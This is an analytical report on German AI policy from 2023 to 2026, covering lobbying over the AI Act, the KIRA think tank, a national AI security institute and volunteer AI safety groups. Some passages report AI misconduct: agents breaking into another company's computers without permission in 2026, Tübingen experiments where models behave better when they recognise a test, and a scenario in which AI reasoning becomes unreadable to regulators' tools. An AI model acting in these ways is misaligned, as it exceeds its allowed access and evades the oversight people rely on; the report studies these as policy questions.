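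*Recommendations to Improve the AI Act* (2023), which the consumer federation vzbv wrote for the trilogue, makes developers responsible for the risks that come with a model and the companies that use it responsible for the risks of their particular use. The federation defended the European Parliament's draft Article 28b against the charge that it was impossible to comply with, arguing that developers would have to reduce only "reasonably foreseeable" risks, for example by making sure that a chatbot doesn't supply plans for a bomb or encourage suicide. It also wanted independent experts to help assess models, and authorities to define independence strictly enough to exclude people with ties to the industry.

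In September, AlgorithmWatch went further in *The AI Act and General Purpose AI* (2023), which grew out of a workshop with the University of Amsterdam whose participants included professors from Berlin, Dortmund and Munich. The paper proposed requiring both developers and the firms that use their models to assess the effects on people's rights repeatedly throughout the system's life and publish the results. Independent auditors would check the assessments, and researchers and civil society groups would get access to data. If somebody suffered a plausible harm, the company would have to prove that it had done what it reasonably could to prevent it.

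This would have closed many gaps but placed a heavy burden on small firms. A ten-person company adding a language model to its customer service would have needed rights and environmental assessments. The brief only asked lawmakers to "consider" treating large and small users differently.

The think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, renamed interface in 2024, considered a wider range of dangers. *Governing General Purpose AI* (2023), by Pegah Maham and Sabrina Küspert, sorted them into unreliability, misuse and systemic risks, and covered both discrimination and biological weapons. The trade union federation DGB seems to have played little part in the dispute over foundation models. Its main interest was AI at work, where unions could also rely on German law. Since 2021, works councils that have to assess an AI system can call in an expert at the employer's expense. The AI Act also requires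 employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system, and lets member states protect workers better than the Act does.

### Authors and training data

Initiative Urheberrecht, an alliance of more than 40 associations of authors and performers, wanted control over what goes into a model. It first wrote to the EU institutions in April 2023, in *Urheber:innen und Künstler:innen fordern Maßnahmen zum Schutz vor generativer KI* (2023). Parliament's text required a "sufficiently detailed summary" of copyrighted training data, but authors can't enforce a claim with a summary that doesn't show whether their book is in the data. *Formulierungsvorschläge für den AI Act* (2023), which the alliance had drafted by September, proposed replacing the summary with a complete, current list of everything used, including the web address of each item.

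LAION had already published something close to such a list for its image data. Outsiders used it to find abuse images, and a photographer used it to sue. Requiring every developer to publish one would have helped safety researchers as well as authors, but it would also have exposed developers to many more lawsuits, which helps explain why they resisted.

The alliance also wanted developers to ask permission before training on a work. It argued that the copyright exceptions for text and data mining don't cover generative AI, because the copying serves to make competing works rather than to find patterns. In case the courts disagreed, it proposed that authors could forbid the use in a website's ordinary terms and conditions, and that they would receive a payment they could not sign away. The first proposal addresses whether a ban in ordinary language is enough, a question the courts later faced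 in *Kneschke v. LAION*.

The government's change of course became known in November, and the alliance held its yearly conference within weeks. During the event, it joined collecting societies and associations from the press, publishing, film and music industries in sending the government a protest. According to Initiative Urheberrecht's *Die Politik von heute ist die Zukunft Europas* (2023), the composer Matthias Hornschuh said that culture and media are as much a part of the economy as the few AI companies for whose benefit the three governments were willing to sacrifice a compromise. A writers' and translators' network representing 16,500 people complained directly to Scholz, Habeck and Wissing in *Offener Brief zur Haltung Deutschlands zur geplanten KI-Grundverordnung*.

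### Companies that build models and companies that use them

After the European Parliament's vote in June 2023, the KI Bundesverband (2023) accused it in a press release of an "unfounded and disproportionate" fear of a new technology. The association's managing director, Daniel Abbou, also signed *Open Letter EU AI Act* (2023), in which company leaders asked the EU to revise the draft but accepted that some regulation was necessary. In October, Aleph Alpha and two smaller German firms joined the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a response to Spain's plan for several tiers of duties. The industry federation BDI and its French counterpart MEDEF wrote to the negotiators on 17 November to oppose two tiers, Table.Media reported. Bitkom also published a position paper for the trilogue.

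By the end of November, the KI Bundesverband had a more complicated position because its members included companies that build models and many more that only use them. It agreed with the three governments that the law should focus on applications, in a statement published under its English name (German AI Association, 2023). But it also wanted developers to be required to give their customers proper documentation.

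The association argued that weak duties for developers could hurt the European developers they were meant to help, because of how liability would work. If a small company uses a language model to sort job applications and the model treats some applicants unfairly, the company bears the legal risk, even though it can't test for this fault properly without information about the model. It will therefore either avoid AI or buy from a supplier rich enough to promise compensation, usually a large American one. The association asked for a clear list of minimum requirements, which was closer to the final Act than to the government's "mandatory self-regulation".

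The KI Bundesverband opposed a special tier for models with systemic risk. After the December 2023 deal on the Act, it objected that computing power is a poor measure because developers are making smaller models that need less of it. It considered the number of business users in the EU a more reliable criterion, but found the additional criteria too vague. The association also regretted that the negotiators had missed the chance to commit Europe to more funding for AI research.

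### Present harms and future catastrophes

AlgorithmWatch refused to support the Future of Life Institute's call for a six-month pause. Its founder, Matthias Spielkamp, said horror scenarios were "designed to distract us" from harms that need attention now, and counted loss of control among the "extremely unrealistic risks". Angela Müller, then its head of policy, added that a pause would strengthen the companies' monopoly on defining ethical AI. AlgorithmWatch traced the warnings to longtermism, the view that improving the distant future should take priority, and accused its followers of neglecting people alive today.

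The accusation about motives was too sweeping. Many researchers who fear a loss of control have no stake in the big companies and want to restrict them. Spielkamp's estimate of the risk also now looks too low. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers without their developer's permission. This was far from human extinction, but it was a case of systems getting out of control. AlgorithmWatch was right, though, that such fears didn't make the present harms any smaller. The same spring it had warned of manipulated images that anyone can produce with a few clicks, and these became a serious problem well before 2026.

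The two camps also disagreed about which models to regulate. Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center wanted strict rules for the strongest ones. AlgorithmWatch's *Generative AI must be neither the stowaway nor the gravedigger* (2023) criticised the proposed tier of "high-impact" models because data and computing power don't measure a model's effect on society. It argued that a large model trained on carefully chosen data may be safer than a small one, and that an ill-intentioned user can do a lot of damage with an average model. The KI Bundesverband had a similar objection to measuring computing power but, unlike AlgorithmWatch, wanted fewer duties.

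AlgorithmWatch's objection is convincing for harassment or fraud, but less so for help with a biological weapon, where the strongest models matter most. The two tiers the EU adopted roughly combine both approaches.

In November 2023 the camps all opposed the government's position, and three letters against it went out within three days. On 26 November AI4People accused France, Germany and Italy of representing non-European interests in *The AI Act and the defense of the public good* (2023). Atomium, the Brussels science and media organisation to which AI4People belongs, also warned that companies regulating themselves might put profit before public safety (Davies, *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists*, 2023). The creative industries sent their letter on 27 November, and AI experts sent the warning about a "historic failure" on 28 November. By the end of the month the German data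 protection authorities had also opposed self-regulation, Table.Media reported.

The groups cooperated only loosely, each writing in its own name and for its own reasons. German researchers did not all agree either. In April, several of the best known had signed LAION's letter asking for lighter duties on open models.

### What became of the demands?

The table compares the demands of 2023 with the AI Act as adopted in 2024.

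| Group | Demand | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| AlgorithmWatch | Duties for developers as well as for firms that use models | Included |
| AlgorithmWatch | Rights assessments by both | Only by some users of high-risk systems, mainly public bodies |
| AlgorithmWatch | No escape through disclaimers | A supplier that has ruled out high-risk uses of its system need not help a customer who ignores this |
| AlgorithmWatch | Data access for researchers and civil society | No such right |
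| vzbv | Rights to complain and to get an explanation | Included, the second for certain high-risk decisions |
| vzbv | Lawsuits by consumer organisations | Included |
| vzbv | Independent experts in the assessment of foundation models | Not required, though the Code of Practice provides for outside evaluators of the most capable models |
| vzbv | No way for providers to exempt themselves from the high-risk list | Providers can do so if they judge that their system poses no significant risk |
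| Initiative Urheberrecht | Complete list of training content | A summary |
| Initiative Urheberrecht | Permission and payment | Neither, but developers need a policy for respecting authors' objections |
| KI Bundesverband | Information for firms that build on a model | Included |
| KI Bundesverband | No tier for systemic risk | Included anyway, with a compute threshold |

A match in the table doesn't show that the group caused the outcome. vzbv made its recommendations three weeks after Parliament had adopted its text, and most of them asked governments to accept what that text already contained. Credit for the consumer rights therefore belongs first to the members of Parliament who wrote them in and to whoever persuaded them earlier. Initiative Urheberrecht wrote its first letter eight weeks before Parliament voted to require a summary of training data. The timing is consistent with influence,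 but rights holders elsewhere in Europe were asking for similar things.

Timing is equally weak evidence of business influence. The BDI and MEDEF sent their letter a day before France, Germany and Italy circulated their joint paper, but the three governments had changed course at least a week earlier. The letter may have reinforced their decision, but it can't have prompted it.

On 26 January 2024, the KI Bundesverband, which represents AI companies, advised the government against rejecting the AI Act. The same day, Initiative Urheberrecht, which represents authors, urged the government to approve it, together with more than 60 associations and organisations. Its head, Katharina Uppenbrink, found the transparency duties too weak but thought they went in the right direction. Germany approved the text a week later. Agreement between two groups with opposing interests probably made this easier,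 but by then every other member state was also ready to vote for the Act, and a German refusal would have been damaging.

### Who should supervise AI in Germany?

From 2025 the groups turned to the drafting of the KI-MIG. AlgorithmWatch asked for a public register of the AI systems that the state uses, and in October 2025 it proposed that the Bundesnetzagentur supervise the register (AlgorithmWatch 2025). In March 2026 Sombetzki (2026) complained to the Bundestag on the organisation's behalf that the government's draft still had no register and that the digital ministry's existing online "marketplace" of AI applications was not binding.

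A citizen who is denied benefits could use such a register to check whether software played a part in the decision. Public authorities will enter their high-risk systems in a planned EU database, but the entries for policing and migration will not be public. A German register could cover more systems, and would help most if it included those used in policing and migration.

vzbv wanted an easy way to complain and an independent advisory board to represent civil society in AI supervision, according to its lobby register entry, *KI verbraucherfreundlich regulieren* (2024). The Bundesnetzagentur now receives complaints, so the federation got at least the first half of this in principle. It still listed both aims on 24 June 2026, almost two weeks after the Bundestag had scheduled its vote on the law.

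Companies worried that the sixteen states might apply the AI Act differently. KI Bundesverband's *AI Act Durchführungsgesetz* (2026) gives the example of a firm that builds AI for schools. Because the states supervise their own public bodies, the firm might have to deal with sixteen authorities that read the same rule differently. In June, Bitkom (2026) called the choice of the Bundesnetzagentur as the central body pragmatic, but wanted it to have binding means of coordinating the states. Researchers had similar doubts, according to Table.Media's *AI oversight in Germany* (2026). Consumer groups and companies thus both had reasons to want one strong contact point, consumer groups for complaints and companies for advice.

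They are less likely to agree about speed. The KI Bundesverband praised a draft rule that treats a plan to test a high-risk system in real conditions as approved if the authority doesn't answer within 30 days. Bitkom's *AI Act kommt nach Deutschland* (2026) put the additional staff for all the new tasks at just over 60. The deadline protects companies from a slow authority, but if too many plans arrive at once, some risky tests could start because nobody had time to read the plan.

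The law did not end the campaign. In July 2026, AlgorithmWatch was still calling for a national ban on remote biometric identification in public, such as recognising faces in a crowd, in *Gemeinwohlorientierte und effektive Umsetzung der EU KI-Verordnung* (2024). On 1 August, after the KI-MIG had taken effect, Bündnis F5, an alliance that includes AlgorithmWatch, was still calling for stronger protection of fundamental rights in its register entry, *Grundrechtsschutz in dem KI-Verordnung Durchführungsgesetz stärken* (2024).

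### The Digital Omnibus and tests before release

In October 2025 the federal government sent Brussels more than ten pages of requested changes for the Digital Omnibus, as heise online's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules* reported. This time the TÜV association, whose members inspect products such as lifts and cars, opposed an important demand of German industry, which was to replace the common rules for high-risk AI with separate ones for each kind of product. When the talks stalled in 2026, it warned that this would lead to a long period without rules and then a patchwork of standards, according to heise online's *Blockade in Brussels*. AlgorithmWatch complained that the EU was rushing the changes through.

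The deadlock also held up a ban on apps that undress people in photographs, a measure few could object to. The Green MEP Sergey Lagodinsky blamed the German Christian Democrats. The Omnibus that took effect in July bans such imagery from December 2026 and delays the high-risk rules.

The association's position benefits its members, because more manufacturers will need inspectors who know about AI if the common rules survive. Still, as the association argues, a company selling both medical devices and machines would find one set of rules easier. But companies have reason to fear queues at the testing bodies. Bitkom warned in February that these bodies must not become a bottleneck, as it says happened with the EU's rules for medical devices.

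The same conflict of interest applies to the strongest German demand after the agent incidents of 2026. In September Franziska Weindauer called for language models to pass a mandatory independent inspection before release. She heads TÜV AI Lab, which the TÜV companies set up to develop tests for AI. According to dts Nachrichtenagentur (2026), she thought involving testers during development was not enough. Her demand goes well beyond the AI Act, which lets developers release a model without anyone's approval. It also goes beyond vzbv's 2023 request for independent experts, who would have taken part in an assessment but could not have stopped a release.

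An inspection would give outsiders a say when a company is under the most pressure to publish. The case for it is strongest for open-weight models, which nobody can recall once they are published. But an inspector needs a standard, and there is no agreed level of dangerous ability at which a model fails. The Tübingen experiments also suggest that some models behave better when they recognise a test.

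The 2026 break-ins that made Weindauer's proposal topical happened while developers were testing their agents, so an inspection before release would have come too late to prevent them. To prevent such cases, the proposal would need to add an inspection of the test environment and the agents' internet access during development.

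## What does the think tank KIRA do?

The KIRA Center is a small think tank in Berlin that tries to influence how the German government and the EU deal with advanced AI. Its name stands for *Zentrum für KI-Risiken und -Auswirkungen*, or Centre for AI Risks and Impacts. Its staff concentrate on the strongest models and what these may soon be able to do, whereas most groups in the AI Act debate started from harms they already saw.

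### People and money

Daniel Privitera founded KIRA in 2023, when he was a doctoral student at Oxford, and still runs it. KIRA is a *gemeinnützige Unternehmergesellschaft*, a type of non-profit limited company. Its official purposes include informing the public about the dangers advanced AI may pose to democracy, according to Implisense's *Kira-Zentrum für KI-Risiken und -Auswirkungen gUG (haftungsbeschränkt)*.

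Organisations that lobby the Bundestag or the federal government declare their staff and finances in a public register, the Lobbyregister. On 30 June 2026, KIRA's entry (R006410) named three lobbyists: Privitera; Anton Leicht, who worked for a member of the Bundestag until the end of 2022; and Philip Fox, who has a doctorate in philosophy from Berlin's Humboldt University. The table combines three versions of the entry, with amounts in thousands of euros. KIRA names only donors who gave more than 10,000 euros and more than a tenth of the year's total.

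| | March–December 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All donations | 70–80 | 140–150 | 170–180 |
| GTR Foundation | 30–40 | 30–40 | 110–120 |
| Reinhard Wiesemann | 10–20 | 50–60 | 30–40 |
| Joel Richard | Not named | 40–50 | Not named |
| Mercator Stiftung | Not named | Not named | 10–20 |
| Spending on lobbying | 20–30 | 40–50 | 110–120 |
| Full-time posts in lobbying | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.25 |

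KIRA lobbies only on its own behalf. It declared no public grants above 10,000 euros in any of these years. It had some business income in 2023 and 2024, but listed donations as its only main source of funding for 2025.

KIRA's weak point is its dependence on one donor, the GTR Foundation, which gave between 20 and 29 per cent of all donations in 2024 and between 61 and 71 per cent in 2025. If the foundation stopped giving, KIRA would lose most of its income. A donor this large can also influence a think tank's choice of subjects without asking for anything. The register lists the amount but describes the gift only as a donation for KIRA's charitable purpose, so the public cannot learn from it what the foundation hopes to achieve.

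In KIRA's defence, its two main demands, binding rules for general-purpose models and more expertise in government, date from 2023 and 2024. The foundation had been a donor since KIRA's first year, but its gift roughly tripled only after those demands were made. The sums are also modest, and KIRA spent less on lobbying in 2023 than Aleph Alpha did.

### The International AI Safety Report

KIRA's staff are better known abroad for the *International AI Safety Report*, which KIRA doesn't publish. The governments at Britain's AI Safety Summit in Bletchley in November 2023 commissioned it to summarise what scientists know about the abilities and risks of advanced AI, and about ways to make it safe. The first full edition (Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) came out in January 2025, shortly before the AI summit in Paris. Privitera, the third listed author, was its lead writer.

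Yoshua Bengio chairs the report. A writing group drafts the text, and an advisory panel comments on it. For the first edition, thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated one panel member. Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat. The experts make the final decisions on content, whereas governments approve the UN climate panel's summary for policymakers line by line. Governments therefore can't delete findings they dislike, but none has formally accepted the findings.

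The second edition came out on 3 February 2026, with more than 100 contributors. It summarises evidence and makes no specific policy recommendations, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards*.

Several people who work in Germany contributed:

- Privitera led the second edition on an interim basis with Sören Mindermann, and advised Bengio during the planning phase from February to July 2025, according to the contributor list in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).
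- Fox belonged to the writing group for both editions.
- Maksym Andriushchenko of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen joined the writing group for the second. He also worked on an update that Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) published between the two editions.
- Antonio Krüger of DFKI sat on the advisory panel.
- Bernhard Schölkopf of Tübingen was a senior adviser to the first edition.

Privitera and Fox help write a neutral summary of the evidence while campaigning for particular policies at home. These roles can conflict, because whoever drafts a summary decides which studies come first and how much doubt to attach to them. However, the summary has about a hundred contributors and a panel with members from rival states, which makes it hard for two people to bias the result. The benefit to KIRA is clearer, since a ministry will listen more readily to people who helped write the reference work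 on the subject.

Privitera had a similar double role in Brussels. He was a vice-chair for the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice, which covers only providers of the most advanced models, and he had publicly called for strict rules for these providers before the AI Act was finished.

### Strict rules for the strongest models

KIRA entered the dispute over foundation models when Germany, France and Italy opposed binding duties for their developers. On 24 November 2023, in an interview with Table.Media, Privitera said that strict rules should apply only to the strongest AI models. KIRA's position was between those of the German government and AlgorithmWatch, which thought a weaker model could do just as much damage.

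KIRA explained in its Lobbyregister entry on the AI Act that the Commission had written its proposal for AI with one narrow purpose, such as driver assistance. KIRA wanted binding duties to evaluate general-purpose models and disclose information about them, and it wanted these duties to fall on the providers, not only on the companies that use the models. It also urged the federal government to approve the text that negotiators agreed on in December 2023.

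The final Act contains all of this, but KIRA deserves little of the credit. The two tiers and the duties for providers were already in the negotiators' draft before the interview. KIRA was then less than a year old, and it first appeared in the lobby register on 2 January 2024, after the negotiators had finished. It may have had some effect on Germany's approval a month later, the one question still open, but two much larger alliances of companies and authors also had an effect.

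### Pooled expertise and a security institute

After the AI Act passed, KIRA turned to the German state's own knowledge of AI. In the October 2024 article that criticised Germany's lack of determination, Privitera and Leicht also pointed to the special committees through which other governments consulted scientists and industry experts. They thought the matter was urgent partly because Germany was about to implement the Act.

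A concrete plan followed on 17 March 2025, between the federal election and the formation of the new government. In *Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht*, Fox and Leicht (2025) proposed an institute with three tasks:

1. It would spot new trends in AI early and explain what they mean for politics.
2. It would advise the government on AI and national security.
3. It would do technical research on threats to national security that involve AI.

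They deliberately left out AI's wider effects on society and any new regulation. They also wanted the institute to do only technical research on safety standards, so that it wouldn't duplicate the work of standards bodies.

They write that the United States and China both assume AI will be central to the economy and society within a few years, and that rivals could use it as a weapon. If the two powers are right, they argue, Germany will be left out. American strategists were already discussing a coalition of the five English-speaking intelligence partners, and Germany could not count on a place in joint defence projects. The argument requires only that fast progress in AI be likely enough to justify insuring against it. They proposed spending about 60 million euros a year, the amount Britain expected to spend on its institute.

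Fox and Leicht argued that Germany couldn't rely on somebody else's institute. Britain and the United States might not share a finding in time, especially one that touched their own interests. Even if they were willing to, somebody in the German government would have to be able to judge the finding and act on it. The EU's AI Office has no mandate for national security, and AI companies may be slower to trust it because it is a regulator. For the same reason, Fox and Leicht wanted a clear division of labour between the German institute and the Bundesnetzagentur, which was to supervise the market.

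Events in 2026 gave some support to the first of these arguments. According to Europe 2031's *Summary* (2026), when Anthropic held back its model Mythos from the public, Europe was at first not part of the coalition that formed around the model to defend computer systems. A German institute might not have changed this, because Anthropic and the American government decided who got access.

The most distinctive part of the plan was the legal form Fox and Leicht wanted, a limited company owned by the federal government, like SPRIND, the federal agency that funds risky inventions. They expected such a company to hire faster and react with less bureaucracy than an ordinary authority. KIRA's register entry on the project, the Bundestag's *AI Security Institute* (2026), adds two demands. One is an exemption from the *Besserstellungsverbot*, which bars bodies funded mainly by federal grants from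 paying their staff better than comparable federal employees. Without the exemption, the institute would compete with AI companies for researchers while offering civil-service pay. The other is later access to classified material, since an institute that studies threats to national security is of limited use if the intelligence services can't tell it what they know.

### How much of the plan did the government adopt?

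Seventeen months after the proposal, AISI Deutschland opened in Berlin.

| | Fox and Leicht, March 2025 | AISI Deutschland, early autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory powers | None | None |
| Scope | Threats to national security | Attack and misuse (BSI), unintended errors (Bundesnetzagentur) |
| Bundesnetzagentur | Separate, with a clear division of labour | Runs the institute at first, together with the BSI |
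| Legal form | Company owned by the federal government | Start under two existing agencies, with proposals for a permanent form under discussion |

The government adopted the general idea of an institute that studies models and can't forbid anything, but began with the kind of structure that Fox and Leicht had warned against. Higher pay and access to classified material will depend largely on the institute's permanent form. Fox and Leicht's worry about mixing advice with regulation may matter less than they thought, at least for frontier models, because only the European Commission can enforce the AI Act's rules on those. An American developer that shows the institute a model therefore has little to fear from the Bundesnetzagentur.

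KIRA can take credit for having a detailed plan for an AI safety institute early. It sent the plan to the chancellery, the foreign office and the ministries for the economy and for digital affairs on the day of publication, but the outgoing government was still in office. The idea was also older than the plan. In Seoul in 2024, Germany, nine other countries and the EU had recommended that states found such institutes. Well-known German AI researchers had also called for one in an open letter, which Fox and Leicht cite. Later the Bitkom association, whose members have far more economic weight than KIRA, demanded an institute because of Mythos.

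As things stood in early October 2026, the government would probably have founded some kind of institute without KIRA. The best evidence of KIRA's influence would be a feature of the institute that few others had asked for, most obviously its being a federal company. If the permanent institute becomes a federal company and pays above the usual scales, KIRA's claim to have influenced it will be much stronger.

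### Computing power

In September 2025 KIRA submitted a 31-page study to the digital ministry's consultation on a national strategy for data centres. The study estimated how demand for AI computing power would grow in the following years and made proposals based on that estimate. The Bundestag's *Ausbau von KI-Rechenkapazität* (2026) lists three of them: bringing political responsibilities together, speeding up planning and permits, and improving data centres' protection against cyberattacks. The third is most closely tied to safety, because a thief who copies a model's parameters gets the model without its provider's controls.

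A month later, Fox (2025) wrote in *The EU's Apply AI Strategy* that the Commission's plan for spreading AI through the economy was sensible but far too timid. He thought Europe could afford its own ambitious frontier AI project if it pooled its resources cleverly and acted quickly.

### Europe 2031

In June 2026 Fox and six co-authors published *Europe 2031*, a scenario told as a short novel with two main characters. All seven wrote in a personal capacity, mostly in their free time, so it isn't a KIRA publication. Fox's co-authors include the investor Judith Dada, who advises the German government on AI, and two people from Arq Foundation, a Brussels think tank that paid for the website and the translation. Leicht's advice "heavily shaped the final storyline", according to Europe 2031's *About* (2026), and Privitera commented on a draft. The journalist Tom Chivers turned the scenario into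 prose.

KIRA expects AI to change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, but in "years rather than decades". Its main evidence is that AI already writes most of the software at the leading companies and has begun to run some of its own research. KIRA doesn't present the story as a prediction, and says that the exact dates are beside the point.

In the story, Europe holds 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power, against 80 per cent for the United States, and makes a series of decisions that each look reasonable:

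- In 2027 Germany and France propose that critical public services use only European AI. When an open model as capable as Mythos sets off a wave of extortion attacks, the organisations that had already switched have the weakest defences.
- In 2028 AI systems stop reasoning in language that people can read, and the tools that regulators rely on fail.
- In 2029 the United States rations access to frontier AI by country, and most of Europe lands in the second tier.
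- In 2030 the leading American AI company buys struggling European carmakers and turns their plants into robot factories.
- In 2031 Washington tries to take control of ASML, the Dutch maker of chip machinery, and Europe has nothing left to bargain with.

Two of these steps relate to developments in Germany. The first points to a risk in the independence that Aleph Alpha sells to ministries, since a weaker model may be a poor defence against attackers who use a stronger one. The second resembles Geiping's experiments in Tübingen with reasoning that produces no text.

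The group makes five recommendations. Europe should invest heavily in energy, chips and data centres, partly with American companies, and form a coalition with countries such as Britain, Canada and Japan. It should make labour markets more flexible while supporting people who lose their jobs, build on its strengths in robotics and industrial AI, and offer voters a positive picture of what AI can do for them.

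### The strategy of September 2026

Fox also co-wrote the *Transformative AI Strategy for Europe*, published on 14 September 2026, which responds to the scenario's warnings with more than 40 recommendations. Its other authors include the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager, the French Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion and Monika Schnitzer, who chairs the German government's council of economic experts. They want Europe to raise its share of the world's AI computing power from 5 to 15 per cent by 2030, with 100 billion euros of its own and 1.5 trillion from private investors, according to Tech.eu's *Europe at "acute risk of marginalisation" unless billions in AI funding committed* (2026).

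Every euro that Europe commits would therefore have to attract fifteen from investors. The target is also harder to reach because it is a share of the world's computing power, not a fixed amount. If the world's computing power grew tenfold by 2030, Europe's would have to grow thirtyfold. According to Krone's *Experten-Papier*, Schnitzer estimated that Europe would need 45 gigawatts of additional power for data centres by 2030 and about 1.3 trillion euros of investment. That is almost 29 billion euros per gigawatt, and she said that European companies couldn't manage it alone.

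Safety is a smaller part of the strategy. It recommends that governments include AI threats in their crisis plans, protect critical infrastructure against AI attacks, and make Europe the world's leading supplier of testing and security technology. The last goal would suit Germany because of its inspection companies and security research.

### Objections to the scenario and the strategy

The plans depend on AI progress staying fast. Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction* notes that the scenario dismisses doubts about whether AI will be profitable. If those doubts are right, Europe could be left with expensive data centres that nobody needs. The strategy has some protection against this because private investors, who will hold back if they expect losses, are supposed to carry most of the cost. But public money could still be wasted,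 along with the political effort of overriding local objections to power lines and data centres.

Frederike's *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast* states another complaint in its title, although Frederike shares the sense of urgency and the frustration with a slow EU. Describing one path in detail can make it look inevitable. If a scenario had five steps, and each had a 70 per cent chance once the previous one had happened, the chance of all five happening would be only 17 per cent. The group's disclaimer that it isn't predicting anything only partly answers this, since it also wants readers to support spending on a scale that Europe has never attempted in peacetime. Still, rationed access to frontier models would be reason enough for a government to act, even if the rest of the scenario, such as an attempt to seize ASML, never happened.

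There is also a tension in the story's first remedy for dependence on America, which is to have American companies help build Europe's data centres. European judges could enforce a contract over a building in Brandenburg, but they couldn't make a company in California deliver its next model. The group replies that Europe can't be fully independent, that it needs leverage instead, and that it should demand guaranteed access in return for land, power and permits. This might work while American companies are short of electricity, but much less well afterwards.

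The most awkward objection to KIRA is that it was founded to study the risks of AI, but its staff now spend much of their effort on getting Europe more AI. Fox and his co-authors admit that the scenario deals almost entirely with sovereignty, and that some of the subjects it neglects are "arguably more pressing". They say there is a serious chance that advanced AI goes badly wrong, in the worst case causing human extinction. They argue that only a strong Europe can do anything about this, and that a strong Europe would be a more responsible power than the United States or China.

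The first half of that defence is convincing, because a region without chips, models or money can't insist on safety tests. The second half is an assumption, and Germany's record is evidence against it. In 2023, when Germany had more hope of a national AI champion than it has now, it used its influence in the EU to oppose binding rules for the strongest models. A Europe with large AI companies to protect might do the same.

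## How is the grassroots AI safety community organised?

KIRA has paid staff who deal with ministries, but many other people in Germany who worry about catastrophic risks from AI belong to volunteer groups. These groups meet in rented offices, at universities and on video calls. Most of them do field-building, which means running courses, events and mentoring to bring more people into AI safety work. AI Safety Berlin does this in the capital, and Safe AI Germany (SAIGE) has tried to do it nationwide since January 2026. The German branch of PauseAI instead recruits people for demonstrations and lobbying against the development of superintelligence, AI more powerful than humanity.

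### AI Safety Berlin

AI Safety Berlin calls itself a network of Berliners in research, policy and field-building. Its organisers include Manuel Allgaier and Trevor Lohrbeer, and its most regular event is a coworking day. According to the group's *AI Safety Lunch + Coworking @ CIC*, anyone can work for free from 10:00 to 18:00 at desks the group rents in the Cambridge Innovation Center (CIC), a shared office building. At 13:00 people introduce themselves and pitch projects if they like. Then they buy their own lunch, and at 14:00 someone gives a talk or leads a workshop.

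AI Safety Berlin's coworking days are small. *AI Safety Lunch + Coworking @ Techspace* lists 15 people, and 22 signed up for an ordinary day at the CIC. The number rose to 32 for *AI Safety Lunch, Coworking & Talk with Ben from ControlAI*, where Ben Balde presented a campaign against extinction risks from AI. More than 100 British lawmakers support the campaign, which is now expanding to Germany. At another meeting, an organiser explained how AI companies might protect their models from theft by the most capable attackers.

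Events held with partners draw larger crowds. After the *Europe 2031* scenario came out, AI Safety Berlin and the student-led AI Policy Initiative at the Hertie School, a private university for public policy, hosted the scenario's co-author Philip Fox at the school. The listing for the event, *Getting European AI Right*, shows 206 participants. They questioned Fox and then split up to talk at tables with people working in safety and policy. All the attendance figures here come from an event platform and probably count registrations, so fewer people may have turned up.

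AI Safety Berlin and BlueDot Impact, a British organisation that runs online AI safety courses, held a forum for researchers, people considering a career change and others curious about the field. In January 2026, the group hosted the Berlin site of a weekend hackathon by Apart Research, which runs hackathons internationally. AI Safety Berlin's *AI Manipulation Hackathon* lists 23 participants. Teams could build tests of how well a model deceives people or tools to detect such deception, and the best could continue their work in Apart's fellowship programme.

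### The Foresight Institute's Berlin node

AI Safety Berlin rents desks at Æthos, a non-profit hub for responsible AI start-ups. Æthos shares a door with the Berlin "AI node" of the Foresight Institute, an American non-profit that supports ambitious technology. The node opened in the first half of 2026. It offers funding, office space and computing power to open projects, according to the institute's *AI for Safety and Science Nodes in Berlin and the Bay Area*. Royes, who manages the node, hopes that people working on related problems will meet on the way to the coffee machine, and says he has already seen this happen.

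Only part of the node's work is AI safety. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* invites applications until 31 October 2026 in three areas: local computing, coordination and accountability, and AI-led science in fields such as biology and nanotechnology. Foresight strongly prefers open-source AI that people can run on their own machines, because it fears both concentrated power and catastrophe. Some neighbouring groups would be uneasy about applying that preference to the strongest models, for the reasons raised in the dispute over LAION.

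### The link to effective altruism

Much of this scene grew out of effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and often counts advanced AI among the most important problems. So did an earlier Berlin research group, the Foundational Research Institute, which was part of the Effective Altruism Foundation and studied how future technology, including AI, might cause suffering on a vast scale. In 2020 it became the Center on Long-Term Risk and moved its base to London.

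The community still has visible ties to the effective altruism movement. AI Safety Berlin and BlueDot Impact advertised their forum on the movement's online forum and explicitly welcomed members of its Berlin group. The hackathon took place in an office with the name of Effektiv Spenden on the doorbell, a charity that recommends where to donate on similar principles. SAIGE's advisers include the directors of the British and Swiss effective altruism organisations, and the founder of AI Safety Aachen also helped run the city's effective altruism group.

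*A Distributed Approach to European AI Safety Coordination* notes that AI safety could grow quickly by using the effective altruism movement's existing conferences, offices and networks. It also describes two drawbacks. Organisers can't advertise an effective altruism conference to outsiders as a conference on AI safety, and local altruism groups may seem less open to other causes once AI takes up most of the discussion.

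### SAIGE and the local groups

Jessica Pu Wang, a mathematician at RWTH Aachen University who had worked for Epoch AI, started SAIGE because she thought Germany was wasting its engineers. In its appeal on the crowdfunding site Manifund, SAIGE points out that 35 per cent of master's degrees in Germany are in science and technical subjects, the highest share in the EU, where the average is 25 per cent. It says virtually none of the best graduates go on to work on the safety of very advanced AI. The small numbers in Tübingen make this plausible, but SAIGE gives no count.

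SAIGE's main programme is a part-time incubator in which mentors supervise small research projects. SAIGE reported on the forum LessWrong that 69 people offered to mentor in the first round, in spring 2026, and that it accepted 22. A "Pivot Track" advises people who already have a career, and 43 had applied by February. Nearly 300 people registered for the launch, a one-hour video meeting on 4 March. The meeting was mostly networking in small groups (BlueDot Impact, *Launch*, 2026). SAIGE's first in-person event, *Talent Needs in AI Safety* (2026), drew 85 people to the Foresight node in April.

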